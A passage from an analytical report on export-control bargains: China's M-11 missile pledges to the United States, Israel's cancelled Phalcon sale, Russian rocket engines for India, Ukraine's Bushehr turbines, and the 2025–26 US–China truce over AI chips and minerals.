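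The regime is not a treaty and has no organisation that checks compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Under a law Congress passed in 1990, if a foreign company knowingly exports Category II items to a country outside the regime, the president must deny it American missile technology and related government contracts for two years. For Category I items, the ban covers all government contracts and all controlled exports. The president can waive either penalty if the waiver is "essential" to national security. China could have gained an exemption by entering a formal understanding with the United States to apply the regime's standards, but never did.

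Most of the dispute concerned the M-11, a Chinese missile designed mainly for export. It could reportedly carry 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres. China argued that this range was below the 300-kilometre limit, but the United States replied that the missile would exceed it with a 500-kilogram load. Pakistan had signed a contract for M-11s, launchers and supporting equipment in 1988, before China made any promises about the missile.

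### The first pledge, 1991–92

In the spring of 1991, American intelligence agencies saw M-11 launchers in Pakistan. That June, the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies, one that launched satellites and one that sold missiles. It also stopped licensing exports of high-speed computers to China and of satellites for launch on Chinese rockets.

Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing in November and announced that China intended to observe the regime's guidelines, which he understood to cover the M-11. No Chinese official joined him at the news conference, and a foreign ministry spokesman said only that China "may consider observing" the guidelines. After Washington asked for a firmer commitment, the ministry said that China "intends to abide" by them, and Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sent Baker a letter on 1 February 1992. Neither government had published the letter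 by 1996. Later in February, China publicly promised to "act in accordance with" the existing guidelines once the United States had "effectively" lifted its sanctions. The United States lifted them on 23 March.

China's public statements never mentioned the M-11. Wolfsthal argues that China knew how the United States interpreted the guidelines and therefore broke its word when it shipped M-11 components. This argument is reasonable, but China could say it had never accepted Baker's interpretation, just as it had never accepted the condition Reagan attached to the 1982 communiqué.

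Doubts about China's compliance arose even before the United States lifted the sanctions. On 31 January, the day before Qian's letter, the New York Times reported intelligence that China had delivered M-11 guidance units to Pakistan. The Bush administration went ahead with the waiver.

American officials believe that China shipped more M-11 equipment to Pakistan in November 1992. The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions in August 1993. *China, Pakistan Hit by U.S. Sanctions for Missile Deal* (Scherr and Dybvik, 1993) reports that Under Secretary of State Lynn Davis found "unambiguous evidence" of a Category II transfer but could not tell whether China had also sent Category I items. Press reports had claimed that intelligence analysts saw perhaps two dozen complete missiles. China and Pakistan denied any violation.

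The administration had a reason to demand strong proof that China had sent complete missiles, because such a finding would have required the harsher sanctions. The lack of a finding is therefore only weak evidence that the missiles never arrived.

### The joint statement of October 1994

The new sanctions affected American exports to China worth an estimated $400 million to $500 million a year, mostly satellites and related technology. Within a week a senior American official said Washington was ready to discuss lifting them. Two American satellite makers, Hughes and Martin Marietta, lobbied hard against the sanctions. The administration then weakened them by moving the licensing of three satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Wolfsthal writes that this move had no noticeable effect on China's behaviour.

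On 4 October 1994, Qian and Secretary of State Warren Christopher signed a public joint statement. China agreed not to export "ground-to-ground missiles" that were "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and the United States agreed to waive the 1993 sanctions. The words "inherently capable" covered any missile that could reach 300 kilometres with a lighter load, which should have settled the argument over the M-11. But Wolfsthal notes that Chinese officials avoided admitting that the M-11 was such a missile.

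The specific promise covered missiles but not missile parts or technology, although the United States had twice imposed sanctions over those. Both governments also reaffirmed their commitment to the regime's guidelines, but what China's commitment included was unclear. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2012) cites a 1996 State Department fact sheet according to which China accepted both the guidelines and the annex, which lists the controlled items. But a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the Department had told Congress that China accepted only the guidelines. Without the annex, China could decide for itself which parts it had promised to control.

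In June 1995 the press reported a CIA finding that China had delivered missile parts to Pakistan in the previous three months. Another reported finding was that China had sent Iran dozens or perhaps hundreds of missile guidance systems between mid-1994 and mid-1995, though it may have sent some before the joint statement. By 1996 most American intelligence agencies reportedly believed that Pakistan was storing more than 30 M-11s in crates at Sargodha Air Force Base. The agencies relied on intercepted messages, informants and satellite photographs of the crates, but had no photograph of a missile outside a crate. The United States imposed no new missile sanctions on China until after the next pledge.

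The agencies also agreed that China was giving Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a missile factory at Rawalpindi. With such a factory, Pakistan would no longer need to import missiles, so China would give up much less by later promising not to export them, and the promise would be less useful to the United States.

### The pledge of 2000 and the regulations of 2002

In February 2000 the United States suspended its review of applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. After months of negotiation, China made a new pledge on 21 November. It said it had no intention of helping any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and it defined those missiles by the payload weight and range used in the Missile Technology Control Regime. It also promised to publish a list of missile-related items and require licences to export them. The pledge was broader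 than the 1994 promise because it covered help with parts and know-how. Still, it was partly a statement of intention, like the American promise to reduce arms sales to Taiwan, and China set no date for publishing the list.

*China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reports that the State Department announced its side of the bargain less than an hour later. It would resume the satellite reviews and waive sanctions on China for past missile aid to Pakistan and Iran. It would penalise the Pakistani and Iranian organisations that had received the aid, but they were already under so many American sanctions that the new penalties would have little effect.

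In the announcement, the Department partly answered the question Davis had left open in 1993, saying that Pakistan's defence ministry had been involved in Category I transfers. Scoblic describes these as complete missile systems, but the category also includes major subsystems and production equipment, and the Department did not specify what China had sent.

On 1 September 2001 President George W. Bush's administration imposed sanctions because a Chinese company had transferred missile technology to Pakistan despite the pledge. The sanctions blocked satellite exports to China for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). China published the promised regulations and control list on 25 August 2002, twenty-one months after the pledge and two months before President Jiang Zemin met Bush in Texas. The sanctions were still in force, so China was not receiving satellite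 exports in return, and it seems more likely to have acted to help the summit succeed.

| Chinese promise | American concession | Time to the next alleged transfer | Evidence for that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991, in writing February 1992 | Waived the 1991 sanctions | About 9 months from the written pledge | Formal American finding on components; complete missiles uncertain |
| October 1994 | Waived the 1993 sanctions | About 6 to 9 months | Leaked intelligence; no sanctions at the time |
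| November 2000 | Waived sanctions for past transfers and resumed satellite reviews | At most 9 months | Sanctions on a Chinese company |
| August 2002 (export regulations) | None announced | At most 13 months, if the transfer came after the regulations | Sanctions on NORINCO, a Chinese arms manufacturer |

The table may make China look more compliant than it was, because the intervals depend on when American agencies noticed a transfer and when somebody disclosed it. Guidance units had reportedly reached Pakistan before the first waiver, so the supply of parts may never have stopped.

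China eventually restricted some exports. Official American sources now indicate that its government is no longer directly involved in transferring complete missile systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). Companies and individuals based in China still supply missile parts and materials. The Bush administration imposed proliferation sanctions on Chinese organisations 20 times, and the Obama administration did so ten times by late 2012, Kan reports. China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the United States and other members blocked its application because of its exports, according to the Arms Control Association.

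Since 2002 the dispute has therefore been more about enforcement than about the government's own sales. In April 2026 the State Department said organisations in China were Iran's main source of a range of equipment and technology used in its ballistic missile programme. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had never tried hard enough to stop such trade, and that after 20 years this "becomes a choice". A government that promises to control exports does not keep its promise if it publishes a control list but lets companies ignore it. But outsiders can rarely tell whether officials tolerated a particular shipment or failed to catch it.

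### Did China act in response to the F-16 sale?

The M-11 shipment of November 1992 came about two months after President George H. W. Bush announced the sale of F-16s to Taiwan. Wolfsthal suggests that China may have sent the equipment to press the United States to cancel the sale. Chinese officials encouraged this interpretation by refusing to discuss their dealings with Pakistan unless Washington reversed the F-16 decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Threatens to End Commitment to Arms Trade Curbs*, Deputy Foreign Minister Liu Huaqiu protested against the 1993 sanctions and accused the United States of hypocrisy for sending advanced weapons to Taiwan while punishing China over Pakistan.

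However, much of the M-11 deal came before the F-16 decision. Pakistan signed its contract in 1988, had launchers in 1991 and had reportedly received guidance units by January 1992. It paid China $83 million in late 1992, when the components arrived, which looks more like delivery on an old order than an improvised reprisal. China also denied sending any missiles, which is a strange way to put pressure on the United States, although it may have assumed that American intelligence would notice the shipment. Liu's protest is weak evidence as well, because he revived the F-16 complaint after months of official silence, when China needed an answer to the new sanctions.

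The F-16 sale may have given China less reason to delay the shipment, but it can't explain why China had agreed to supply the M-11 or had already begun to do so.

There is stronger evidence that the F-16 sale led China to withdraw from the permanent Security Council members' talks on arms sales to the Middle East, because China complained openly that the sale violated the 1982 communiqué. But China had been reluctant to take part. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service believe it joined in 1991 because of pressure after the Gulf War and American threats to its normal trade status. At the third meeting, in May 1992, it refused to include missiles in the guidelines on weapons of mass destruction. The F-16 sale therefore explains the timing of China's withdrawal better than it explains why the talks were failing.

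Wolfsthal attributes much of this conflict to different fears. China's air force consisted mostly of ageing copies of Soviet aircraft, so China worried about its neighbours' fighters. It had lived within range of foreign missiles for years and worried less about a few more countries acquiring them. The United States worried about missiles and was a leading exporter of fighters. Wolfsthal proposed that the United States limit sales of advanced aircraft to the region in return for a Chinese commitment that explicitly covered the M-11. Under that bargain, each government could have resumed its sales if the other cheated. But the United States would have had to admit that the F-16 sale broke its 1982 promise, and Wolfsthal expected this to be the hardest part.

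### The 1997 promise on nuclear trade with Iran

The United States and China signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985. Congress then barred American nuclear exports under it until the president certified that China was meeting nonproliferation conditions, and no president did so for twelve years.

China became an important nuclear supplier to Iran. Chinese companies signed a contract in 1989 to provide a device for separating isotopes and another in 1991 to provide a small reactor. China also reportedly trained Iranian engineers and planned to sell Iran a plant that would turn uranium ore into a gas suitable for enrichment. In 1992 the two governments agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy, including on two 300-megawatt power reactors.

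In October 1997 China promised not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), President Clinton issued the certifications in 1998 that finally allowed the U.S.-China nuclear cooperation agreement to take effect. The two countries renewed the agreement in 2015.

The best evidence that China kept the promise is indirect. According to official American sources, China's government no longer takes part directly in nuclear proliferation. The Congressional Research Service lists American sanctions on Chinese companies over Iran from 2023 to 2025, all of which concern ballistic missiles. Clinton's officials had an interest in describing China's record favourably in 1998, but later administrations that were far more hostile to China would have had strong reason to publicise a new Chinese nuclear project in Iran.

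The nuclear promise was easier to interpret than the missile pledges. It named one recipient and covered both civilian and military projects, so nobody had to judge whether a reactor was peaceful or calculate how far a missile would fly with a lighter load. The word "new" could still have caused disputes without a list of old contracts like the one in Russia's 1995 annex.

A breach involving a large project would also have been easier to notice. China had estimated that building the two power reactors and training their operators would take nine or ten years. Iran had joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had visited six of its sites in 1992. Small nuclear parts, however, are as hard to detect as missile parts. Between December 1994 and mid-1995, a Chinese state company reportedly shipped 5,000 ring magnets, for use in enriching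 uranium, to a laboratory in Pakistan. The order was worth about $70,000, and the public learned of it only in February 1996. One can therefore be fairly confident that China built no new reactor in Iran, but less confident that it sent no small components.

China gave up little by promising to start no new nuclear projects in Iran, because its largest project there, the reactor deal, had already been stalled for two years. The deal was in trouble by 1995 because China and Iran disagreed over designs, sites and payment. Some American officials also doubted that Iran could pay. In September 1995, Qian reportedly told Christopher that the deal would not go ahead, though he later said it was only suspended.

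China sold Saudi Arabia about 36 intermediate-range missiles in 1987 for $3 billion or more. Its M-11 contract with Pakistan was much smaller, with $98 million reportedly paid or promised by 1994. China charged about $40 million to $50 million to launch a large satellite, so losing two or three launches would have cancelled out that revenue. Money alone therefore does not explain why China risked its satellite business for the M-11. Pakistan was a longtime ally and India's rival, and China maintained that its sales improved the balance of power in South Asia.

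The people who profited from missile sales may also have had little to do with the promises. Some analysts believed well-connected military officials controlled arms exports and did not answer to the foreign ministry, which negotiated with Washington. Others doubted that such sensitive sales could go ahead without approval from China's top leaders. The second view fits the M-11 case better, because the companies the United States penalised in 1993 were under the direct control of China's cabinet.

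The American concessions were different too. In return for each missile pledge, the United States gave China relief from penalties for an earlier transfer, so a new breach gave Washington more relief to offer in the next bargain. China also had reason to expect any penalty to be brief. The 1991 sanctions lasted nine months and the 1993 sanctions fourteen, both close to the one-year penalty that was too short to deter the supplier in the repeated game.

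Permission to launch American satellites could have been a continuing reward for China, but China could not count on it even if it stopped exporting missiles. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned the export of American satellites for launch in China unless the president granted a waiver. A president could therefore refuse a waiver over human rights.

The United States had shown that it was willing to withhold the benefits of the nuclear agreement by doing so for twelve years. Once the agreement took effect, China could gain from nuclear trade each year and would risk losing that trade if it started a new project in Iran. But China never had to choose between the trade and a lucrative Iranian order, so its restraint does not show how large an order it would have refused. From 2006, UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme gave China another reason to stay out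 of it.

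## Three restrictions that mostly lasted

Broken promises to withhold arms are easier to remember and research than kept ones, because they usually result in sanctions, hearings and leaked documents, while a kept promise leaves no shipment to report. Anyone who judged bargained restrictions by well-known cases such as the F-16s for Taiwan or Russia's weapons for Iran would therefore probably overestimate how often they fail.

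Three less famous restrictions held up better. Israel stopped selling weapons to China, Russia sold India rocket engines without the technology to make them, and Ukraine refused to supply turbines for an Iranian nuclear reactor. Because these cases were chosen as successes, they cannot show how often such promises last, but they offer evidence of why suppliers keep them.

### Israel's radar aircraft for China

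Israel began selling arms to China around 1980, more than a decade before the two countries established diplomatic relations. *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron 2013) reports that they had made more than sixty deals by 2000, worth $1 billion to $2 billion on conservative estimates. Israel's own forces bought too little to support its arms industry, which earned over 70 percent of its income from exports. The sales to China also gave Israel access to China's leaders.

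In 1996 Israel agreed to supply China with the Phalcon, an airborne radar that tracks many aircraft and ships at long range. An Israeli state company was to install it on Russian-built planes. Boese (2000), in *Israel Halts Chinese Phalcon Deal*, put the price of four systems at about $1 billion. Options for more aircraft could have raised the total to $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Makes a Smart Retreat*.

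American officials feared that the Phalcon would shift the military balance in the Taiwan Strait and lead to American deaths in a war there. But they did not object publicly until October 1999, when the first plane landed in Israel for conversion. Israeli accounts cited in Kumaraswamy's *Israel-China Relations and Phalcon Controversy* maintain that Washington had known about the deal since at least 1996 and kept quiet. Boese describes the American opposition as long-held, so officials may have objected in private. Israel argued that the radar contained no protected American technology, and Washington never disputed this. The United States therefore needed leverage other than control over its own components.

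The United States had plenty of leverage over Israel. President Bill Clinton had requested $2.82 billion in aid to Israel for the following year. Representative Sonny Callahan, who chaired the House subcommittee on foreign aid, proposed withholding $250 million of it, the price of one Phalcon, unless the Pentagon certified that the sale did not threaten American security. Five senior senators warned that Israel might also lose a package worth several billion dollars, which the two governments were discussing as part of a possible peace agreement with Syria.

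Prime Minister Ehud Barak had hinted to President Jiang Zemin in April 2000 that Israel would complete the sale. On 11 July, the first day of a peace summit Clinton hosted for Israel and the Palestinians, Barak told Clinton that Israel would not complete it. Callahan then dropped his proposal.

Callahan's cut would have taken $250 million in aid from Israel, against about $1 billion in sales from the contract, but Congress votes on aid every year and could have repeated the cut. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the repeated game, losing $250 million every year, starting next year, is equivalent to losing about $2.25 billion today. That is more than the whole contract, even if all of it were profit. Israel also relied on the United States for advanced weapons and diplomatic support that no other country could replace.

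Barak's spokesman said that Israel would "continue to look for ways to implement the [Phalcon] deal" if circumstances changed. After George W. Bush became president in January 2001, Israeli officials asked his administration to reconsider, and it refused. In July Prime Minister Ariel Sharon wrote to Jiang that the decision was final, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Cancels Radar Deal With China*. Israel and the United States had both changed leaders within a year, and Israel still wanted the sale. The restriction lasted because Bush opposed the sale as firmly as Clinton had.

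China at first demanded $1.2 billion in compensation, because it claimed military as well as financial losses. In early 2002 Israel reportedly agreed to pay $350 million. Globes' *Israel to pay China $350m compensation for cancelled Phalcon deal* (2002) reported that China had already paid an advance of $200 million, so about $150 million of the settlement was a penalty for breaking the contract. (Kumaraswamy gives a slightly smaller advance and mentions a claim that the compensation was only $75 million.)

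Israel recovered much of the lost business by selling the Phalcon to India in 2003, as reported in The Forward's *China Crisis Straining U.S.-Israel Ties*. The United States had offered Israel no compensation for the cancellation, but Kumaraswamy suggests that its approval of the Indian sale was a form of compensation. France later limited its losses the same way, by selling Egypt the Mistral ships it had built for Russia. The state that sought the restriction can make the forbidden sale less tempting by helping the supplier find an acceptable buyer, and this may require very little of it.

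### The Harpy dispute and Israel's export law

The Harpy is an Israeli drone that seeks out radar stations and destroys them by crashing into them. By 1999 Israel had reportedly sold China about one hundred for $55 million to $70 million, according to *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (Shichor 2005). Israel had told Washington about this sale too, and Washington was unhappy but did not explicitly object. In January 2003, at American request, Israel suspended all negotiations on new military exports to China. But later that year it agreed to renew China's stock of Harpy spare parts, and components for the work reached Israel in 2004.

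By December 2004 the Pentagon believed that Israel was upgrading the drones, perhaps with sensors that could find a radar after its operators switched it off. Israel considered the work part of the original sale, but the United States considered it a new deal, which Israel should have reported under understandings the two governments reached after the Phalcon dispute. Both positions were plausible, since a maintenance contract commonly replaces old parts with better ones. In 1992 an American official had defended the sale of new F-16s to Taiwan by citing a shortage of spare parts.

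The United States demanded that Israel keep the Chinese-owned components, report all its past military transfers to China and remove the officials responsible. It also suspended Israeli participation in several weapons projects, including the Joint Strike Fighter (later the F-35). On 16 August 2005 the two defence ministries signed a classified memorandum of understanding. Israel was to end the Harpy deal, pay China compensation again, tighten its export controls and consult Washington about sales to sensitive countries. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* (2005) reported that the United States would restore the joint projects gradually, as Israel met its commitments. This gave Israel a reason to comply at each step.

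It is unclear how much control over its exports Israel gave up. A Pentagon spokesman said the memorandum "doesn't create any veto power for the United States", and another spokesman described a "consultative process", according to The Washington Times (2005). Evron, citing Israeli press reports, writes that Israel needs American approval for any defence or dual-use export to China. Both descriptions could be accurate in practice, because Israel has lost access to a fighter programme over one drone contract and is unlikely to go ahead with a sale if Washington objects during consultation.

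American officials also wanted to change how Israel made these decisions. Until 2006 one unit in the Ministry of Defense promoted arms exports and licensed them, and other ministries sometimes did not know what it had approved. Israel moved licensing to a separate agency within the ministry and passed a Defense Export Control Law in 2007. The law gave the foreign ministry a formal role in licensing and introduced heavy penalties. It also incorporated the restrictions of the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, neither of which Israel had joined.

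The Israeli parliament could repeal the law, but the law still works as a commitment device because officials must now enforce the restriction and companies that ignore it risk prosecution. Evron reports that the Ministry of Defense, which had been the main target of American anger, became stricter than Washington. According to Israeli critics, it blocked exports of security equipment that the United States allowed, so Israeli firms lost contracts for the 2008 Beijing Olympics to Western firms. Shichor reports instead that Washington had already kept Israeli defence firms out of the Olympic tenders in 2004. In either case, the restriction came to cover more than radar aircraft and drones.

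### Israeli exports to China since 2005

The Israeli government does not appear to have resumed arms sales to China. Military delegations began visiting again in 2010, according to the Middle East Institute's *Sino-Israeli Security Relations*, but the Hudson Institute noted in 2017 that China was still not buying Israeli weapons. The Times of Israel's *10 Israelis set to be indicted for illegally exporting missiles to China* says that, as a settled practice, Israel exports no security products to China without Washington's consent.

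Private companies have been less reliable. Space War reported that an Israeli electronic system, licensed for sale to a French firm, had ended up in China. The journal Israel Defense identified it as a miniature cooling device for missiles, and the head of the export control agency resigned. In 2021 Israeli prosecutors said they planned to charge ten people and three companies over the secret export of dozens of cruise missiles to China. The alleged broker had been investigated in 2006 for trying to sell China drones without a permit. If the accusations are true, an Israeli firm committed a serious breach, but the government's plan to prosecute suggests it still meant to keep its promise.

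The restriction looks weaker when judged by its effect on China's capability. In 2001 Israeli officials called the American objection a "mistake" because they expected China to buy a similar radar from Russia or France, or to develop one. China then built its own radar aircraft, the KJ-2000, on the same type of Russian airframe, and it entered service in the mid-2000s. Phalcon deliveries would have started in October 2001, so the cancellation seems to have delayed China by a few years. It may also have left China with a less capable aircraft, at least initially.

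Civilian trade also grew quickly. Evron reports that total trade between Israel and China rose from about $860 million in 2000 to over $8 billion in 2012. Integrated circuits and communications components were among Israel's main high-tech exports, and some Israeli companies revealed their source code to win Chinese customers. Evron warns that such products can help modernise China's military. However, about 70 percent of Israeli exports to China came from two companies, a subsidiary of the American chipmaker Intel and a producer of fertilisers and minerals, so the trade that could help in this way was more limited than the total suggests.

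Dependence on the United States best explains why Israel has kept its promise for two decades, but keeping it has also cost Israel little. The EurAsian Times (2026) reports that Israel exported a record $19.2 billion in arms in 2025, so its defence industry has evidently found enough customers without China.

### Russian rocket engines for India

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which must be kept extremely cold. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, and India wanted it for a rocket that could carry heavy communications satellites to high orbits. In 1991 the Soviet space export company Glavkosmos agreed to supply the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) with two engines and the technology to make more.

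The United States objected that the deal violated the Missile Technology Control Regime, because a country can use space-launch technology to build missiles. In May 1992 it barred both organisations from American government contracts and licensed American exports, and banned imports from them. The sanctions were to last two years, according to a State Department announcement in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists. The other members of the regime agreed that the sale broke its guidelines.

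It is doubtful that the engine itself was a danger. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) points out that no country had fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. A military missile has to stand ready for long periods, and the liquid hydrogen that fuels the engine boils away. But the deal would have included methods and equipment with other uses, and Washington could not easily make an exception for India while pressing China over missile exports.

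In July 1993 Russia agreed to sell finished engines without the production technology. That September, the United States agreed to let Russian rockets launch up to eight commercial satellites to high orbits by the end of 2000. Russia had been largely excluded from that market. The two countries also agreed to work together on a space station, and NASA contracted to pay Russia $400 million for the early stages. These were substantial rewards because the Russian space industry had lost most of its government funding.

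The Week, citing ISRO's records, reports that Russia formally suspended the original contract in October 1993. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reports that an Indian minister told parliament Russia would now sell India four engines, with an option for three more, "without transfer of technology". India took all seven, and FlightGlobal reported that Russia would add two mock-ups for ground tests. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press* puts the number at up to nine engines.

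India thus received more engines than it had originally ordered. This helped the restriction last, because Russia gave up only part of the sale and kept India as a customer. In the repeated game, this reduced s, the yearly gain from breaking the promise, from the value of the whole deal to the value of the technology alone. India also had less reason to look for another supplier or retaliate against Russia, since it could begin launching its new rocket with Russian engines.

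Some of the technology may have reached India anyway. In September 1993 Indian space scientists, including one at ISRO, claimed that Russian experts had already given their colleagues in India drawings of the engine. If the claim is true, somebody on the Russian side had undermined the promise before it formally took effect. But the scientists may also have wanted to reassure the Indian public that the programme was on course.

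Drawings alone would not have enabled India to build a cryogenic engine, which also requires special materials, test facilities and skilled workers. After the Russian deal changed, the Indian government approved 3.35 billion rupees (about $108 million) to develop its own cryogenic stage and planned to test it by the end of 1998, according to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*. India first launched a rocket with its own cryogenic engine in April 2010, but the launch failed. India succeeded in January 2014, more than twenty years after Russia withdrew its help. A full technology transfer would also have taken years, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay the restriction caused.

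The restriction did little to slow India's missile programme. The Wisconsin Project cites press reports that Russian organisations began helping India in the mid-1990s with the Sagarika, a ballistic missile for submarines. If those reports are accurate, Russia kept its promise about an engine with hardly any military use while directly helping with a missile. The United States had chosen to restrict an item that it could name in a contract and observe on a launch pad, but help with missile design was much harder to see.

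The promise eventually stopped mattering because India no longer needed the Russian technology. The Moscow Times' *Roscosmos Exploring Rocket Engine Sales to India* (2025) reports that President Vladimir Putin and Prime Minister Narendra Modi noted "mutually beneficial cooperation" on rocket engines in December 2025. It also reports that Russia's space agency was exploring further sales. These talks concern a different class of engine and do not break the 1993 agreement.

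### Ukrainian turbines for Bushehr

In January 1995 Russia signed an $800 million contract to complete a 1,000-megawatt reactor that German engineers had begun at Bushehr, Iran, in 1974 and abandoned after the Iranian revolution. *Russian-Iranian Nuclear Cooperation* (Parrish and Wehling, 1998) reports that Russia was to finish the work within four and a half years. Turboatom, a state-owned company in Kharkiv, Ukraine, was to supply the turbines as a subcontractor.

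The United States opposed the whole project, fearing that Iran would use it to gain nuclear expertise for weapons. It could not persuade Russia to withdraw, so it turned to Ukraine. In February 1998 the State Department announced that an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation with Ukraine "would certainly be linked" to the turbine sale, according to the Acronym Institute's *US-Ukraine Discord over Iran* (1998). American companies could not export reactors or major nuclear components to Ukraine without such an agreement.

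On 6 March, during a visit by Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, Ukraine announced that it would not supply the turbines or cooperate with Iran on nuclear projects. In return it got the nuclear agreement, which the two governments formally signed on 6 May (Zaborsky 1999, *US-Ukrainian Nuclear Cooperation*). The United States also agreed to support Ukraine's entry into the Missile Technology Control Regime. It had previously required new members to give up their offensive missiles, but it let Ukraine keep some of its programmes (Diamond 1998, *U.S., Ukraine Sign Nuclear Accord, Agree on MTCR Accession*).

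Nuclear Engineering International's *Ukraine reluctantly pulls out of Bushehr* reported that Ukraine's foreign minister estimated the loss at $45 million. That was about 6 percent of the value of the Russian contract, but almost all of it fell on one city, Kharkiv. The government had delayed the decision because of domestic pressure to go ahead. To reduce the harm, the agreement provided for sending experts to the city to examine the problem, the foreign minister said at a press conference transcribed by the Acronym Institute.

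Ukraine did not supply the turbines, and the United States could confirm this without inspectors by watching one factory and one construction site. A turbine for a large power station weighs hundreds of tonnes, takes years to build and has to stand in a known place.

But a turbine only turns steam into electricity, and Ukraine was not the only country that could make one. The environmental group Bellona reported that Russian officials were already discussing where else to place the order. In November 1998 Russia and Iran agreed to speed up the project and study additional reactors, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Iran and Russia Deepen Nuclear Cooperation* (1998). A Russian manufacturer supplied the turbine, and Bushehr began producing electricity in September 2011, about twelve years later than the contract had scheduled. The project suffered so many technical, financial and political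 problems that Ukraine's refusal can explain little of the delay.

Substitution also made Ukraine's promise easier to keep. Once Russia had filled the order, Iran no longer needed a Ukrainian turbine, so Ukraine gave up nothing more by refusing to sell one. The American reward continued, and the US company Westinghouse later supplied fuel for Ukrainian reactors that had depended on Russia. A researcher who measured only how long the promise lasted would count it as a great success, even though it lasted partly because it no longer kept Iran from getting a turbine.

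The United States may have gained more from the other terms. Ukraine accepted controls on its nuclear and missile exports, including what the Los Angeles Times' *Kiev Drops Nuclear Deal With Iran* (1998) called "de facto American veto power". Ukraine had inherited a large part of the Soviet missile industry, so these controls covered many possible sales. But they were much harder to enforce than a ban on one turbine, and in 2001 traders smuggled about a dozen Kh-55 cruise missiles from Ukraine to Iran.

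### Coercion and bargains between equals

All three suppliers were weaker than the United States and needed something from it. They may therefore have given in to pressure, in which case their restraint is weak evidence about promises between states of similar power.

The objection is strongest for Israel. In 2000 Callahan threatened to take away aid that Israel already received, and the United States offered little new. The 2005 memorandum restored projects that the United States had suspended. Russia and Ukraine also faced pressure, but they gained launches, space-station work and nuclear cooperation they had not had before, so their promises fit the definition of a bargained restriction much better than Israel's.

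For a supplier deciding whether to keep its promise, the difference between a threat and a reward matters less than it may seem. In the repeated game, b is the gap between how the counterpart treats a supplier that complies and one that does not. Losing $250 million in existing aid and missing out on $250 million in new aid create the same gap. The difference matters more to the counterpart, because a reward takes money or political effort every year and a successful threat takes neither. The counterpart may therefore be tempted to stop providing the reward. Restrictions based on threats should last longer, provided the supplier stays dependent, and Israel's record probably overstates how long a promise between equals would last.

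Dependence alone cannot explain the Russian case, however. Russia made its promise about India in 1993 and its promise about Iranian arms in 1995, under the same president and to the same counterpart. It abandoned the Iranian promise in 2000 but did not revive the technology transfer to India. Russia could still sell India engines, while it was supposed to stop selling Iran arms altogether. The launch quota ran until the end of 2000 and the space-station partnership continued long afterwards, whereas the benefits of the Iranian deal were largely used up by the time it became most costly. India was also developing its own engine, so it had less and less reason to pay for Russian technology, while Iran still wanted Russian missiles.

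China's 1997 nuclear promise on Iran is the closest example of a lasting restriction by a major power that did not depend on the United States for its security, but China gave up little by making it. No case here shows a supplier about as strong as the state it bargained with refusing a very valuable sale for decades.

Israel and China once had a more even bargain, since each supplied the other's adversaries and neither relied on the other for protection. Evron reports that in the 1980s Israel persuaded China to stop transferring ballistic missiles to Arab countries and in return stopped selling arms to Taiwan. In 1992 Israel's aircraft industry wanted to save jobs by selling Taiwan 40 Kfir fighters for $400 million to $1 billion. Kumaraswamy writes that supporters of the sale pointed to China's arms exports to Syria and other Israeli adversaries, but the Israeli foreign ministry blocked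 the sale.

The bargain was imperfect, since Israel later reportedly sold Taiwan a newer version of the Harpy. But it led Israel to refuse a large order when its defence industry badly needed one. Israel could influence China's exports mainly through its own arms trade with Beijing. Evron argues that after the United States made Israel end that trade in 2005, Israel had no substantial way to influence China's actions in the Middle East.

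## AI chips and critical minerals in the United States–China truce

In most of the earlier bargains, a state made a concession so that a supplier would withhold goods from somebody else. In the trade truce of 2025 and 2026, the United States and China bargain over goods that they sell to each other. The United States relaxes or suspends restrictions on advanced technology, and in return China relaxes or suspends restrictions on minerals that American factories need. Each government is a supplier, a recipient and a counterpart, and either could break its promise by tightening its restrictions.

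The repeated game still applies, but the incentives differ. A supplier that tightens its controls gains security, because its rival gets less of something useful for weapons or AI, but it loses sales. Exporters such as Nvidia therefore want their government to keep the promise, whereas arms makers usually wanted theirs to break it. Many breaches are also easier to see, because a new regulation is public the day a government issues it, while American agencies needed months to find some of China's missile shipments. But a government can also tighten controls by approving licences slowly, and the other side may not be able to tell whether the delay is deliberate.

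### Geneva, London and the H20 chip

On 3 December 2024, China's Commerce Ministry restricted exports to the United States of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many observers saw this as retaliation for President Joe Biden's wider controls on chip technology. The notice, which 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026) reprints, has two clauses. One prohibits exports to American military users or for military purposes. The other stops nearly all licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and orders stricter checks on graphite. The ministry also threatened legal action against anyone in a third country who passed such goods on to the United States.

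In April 2025 President Donald Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world. China responded by raising its own tariffs and requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and for the magnets made from them. Within weeks some car factories were running short of magnets. In April the United States also told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the American limits of October 2023, so the new requirement stopped sales that had been legal, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge.

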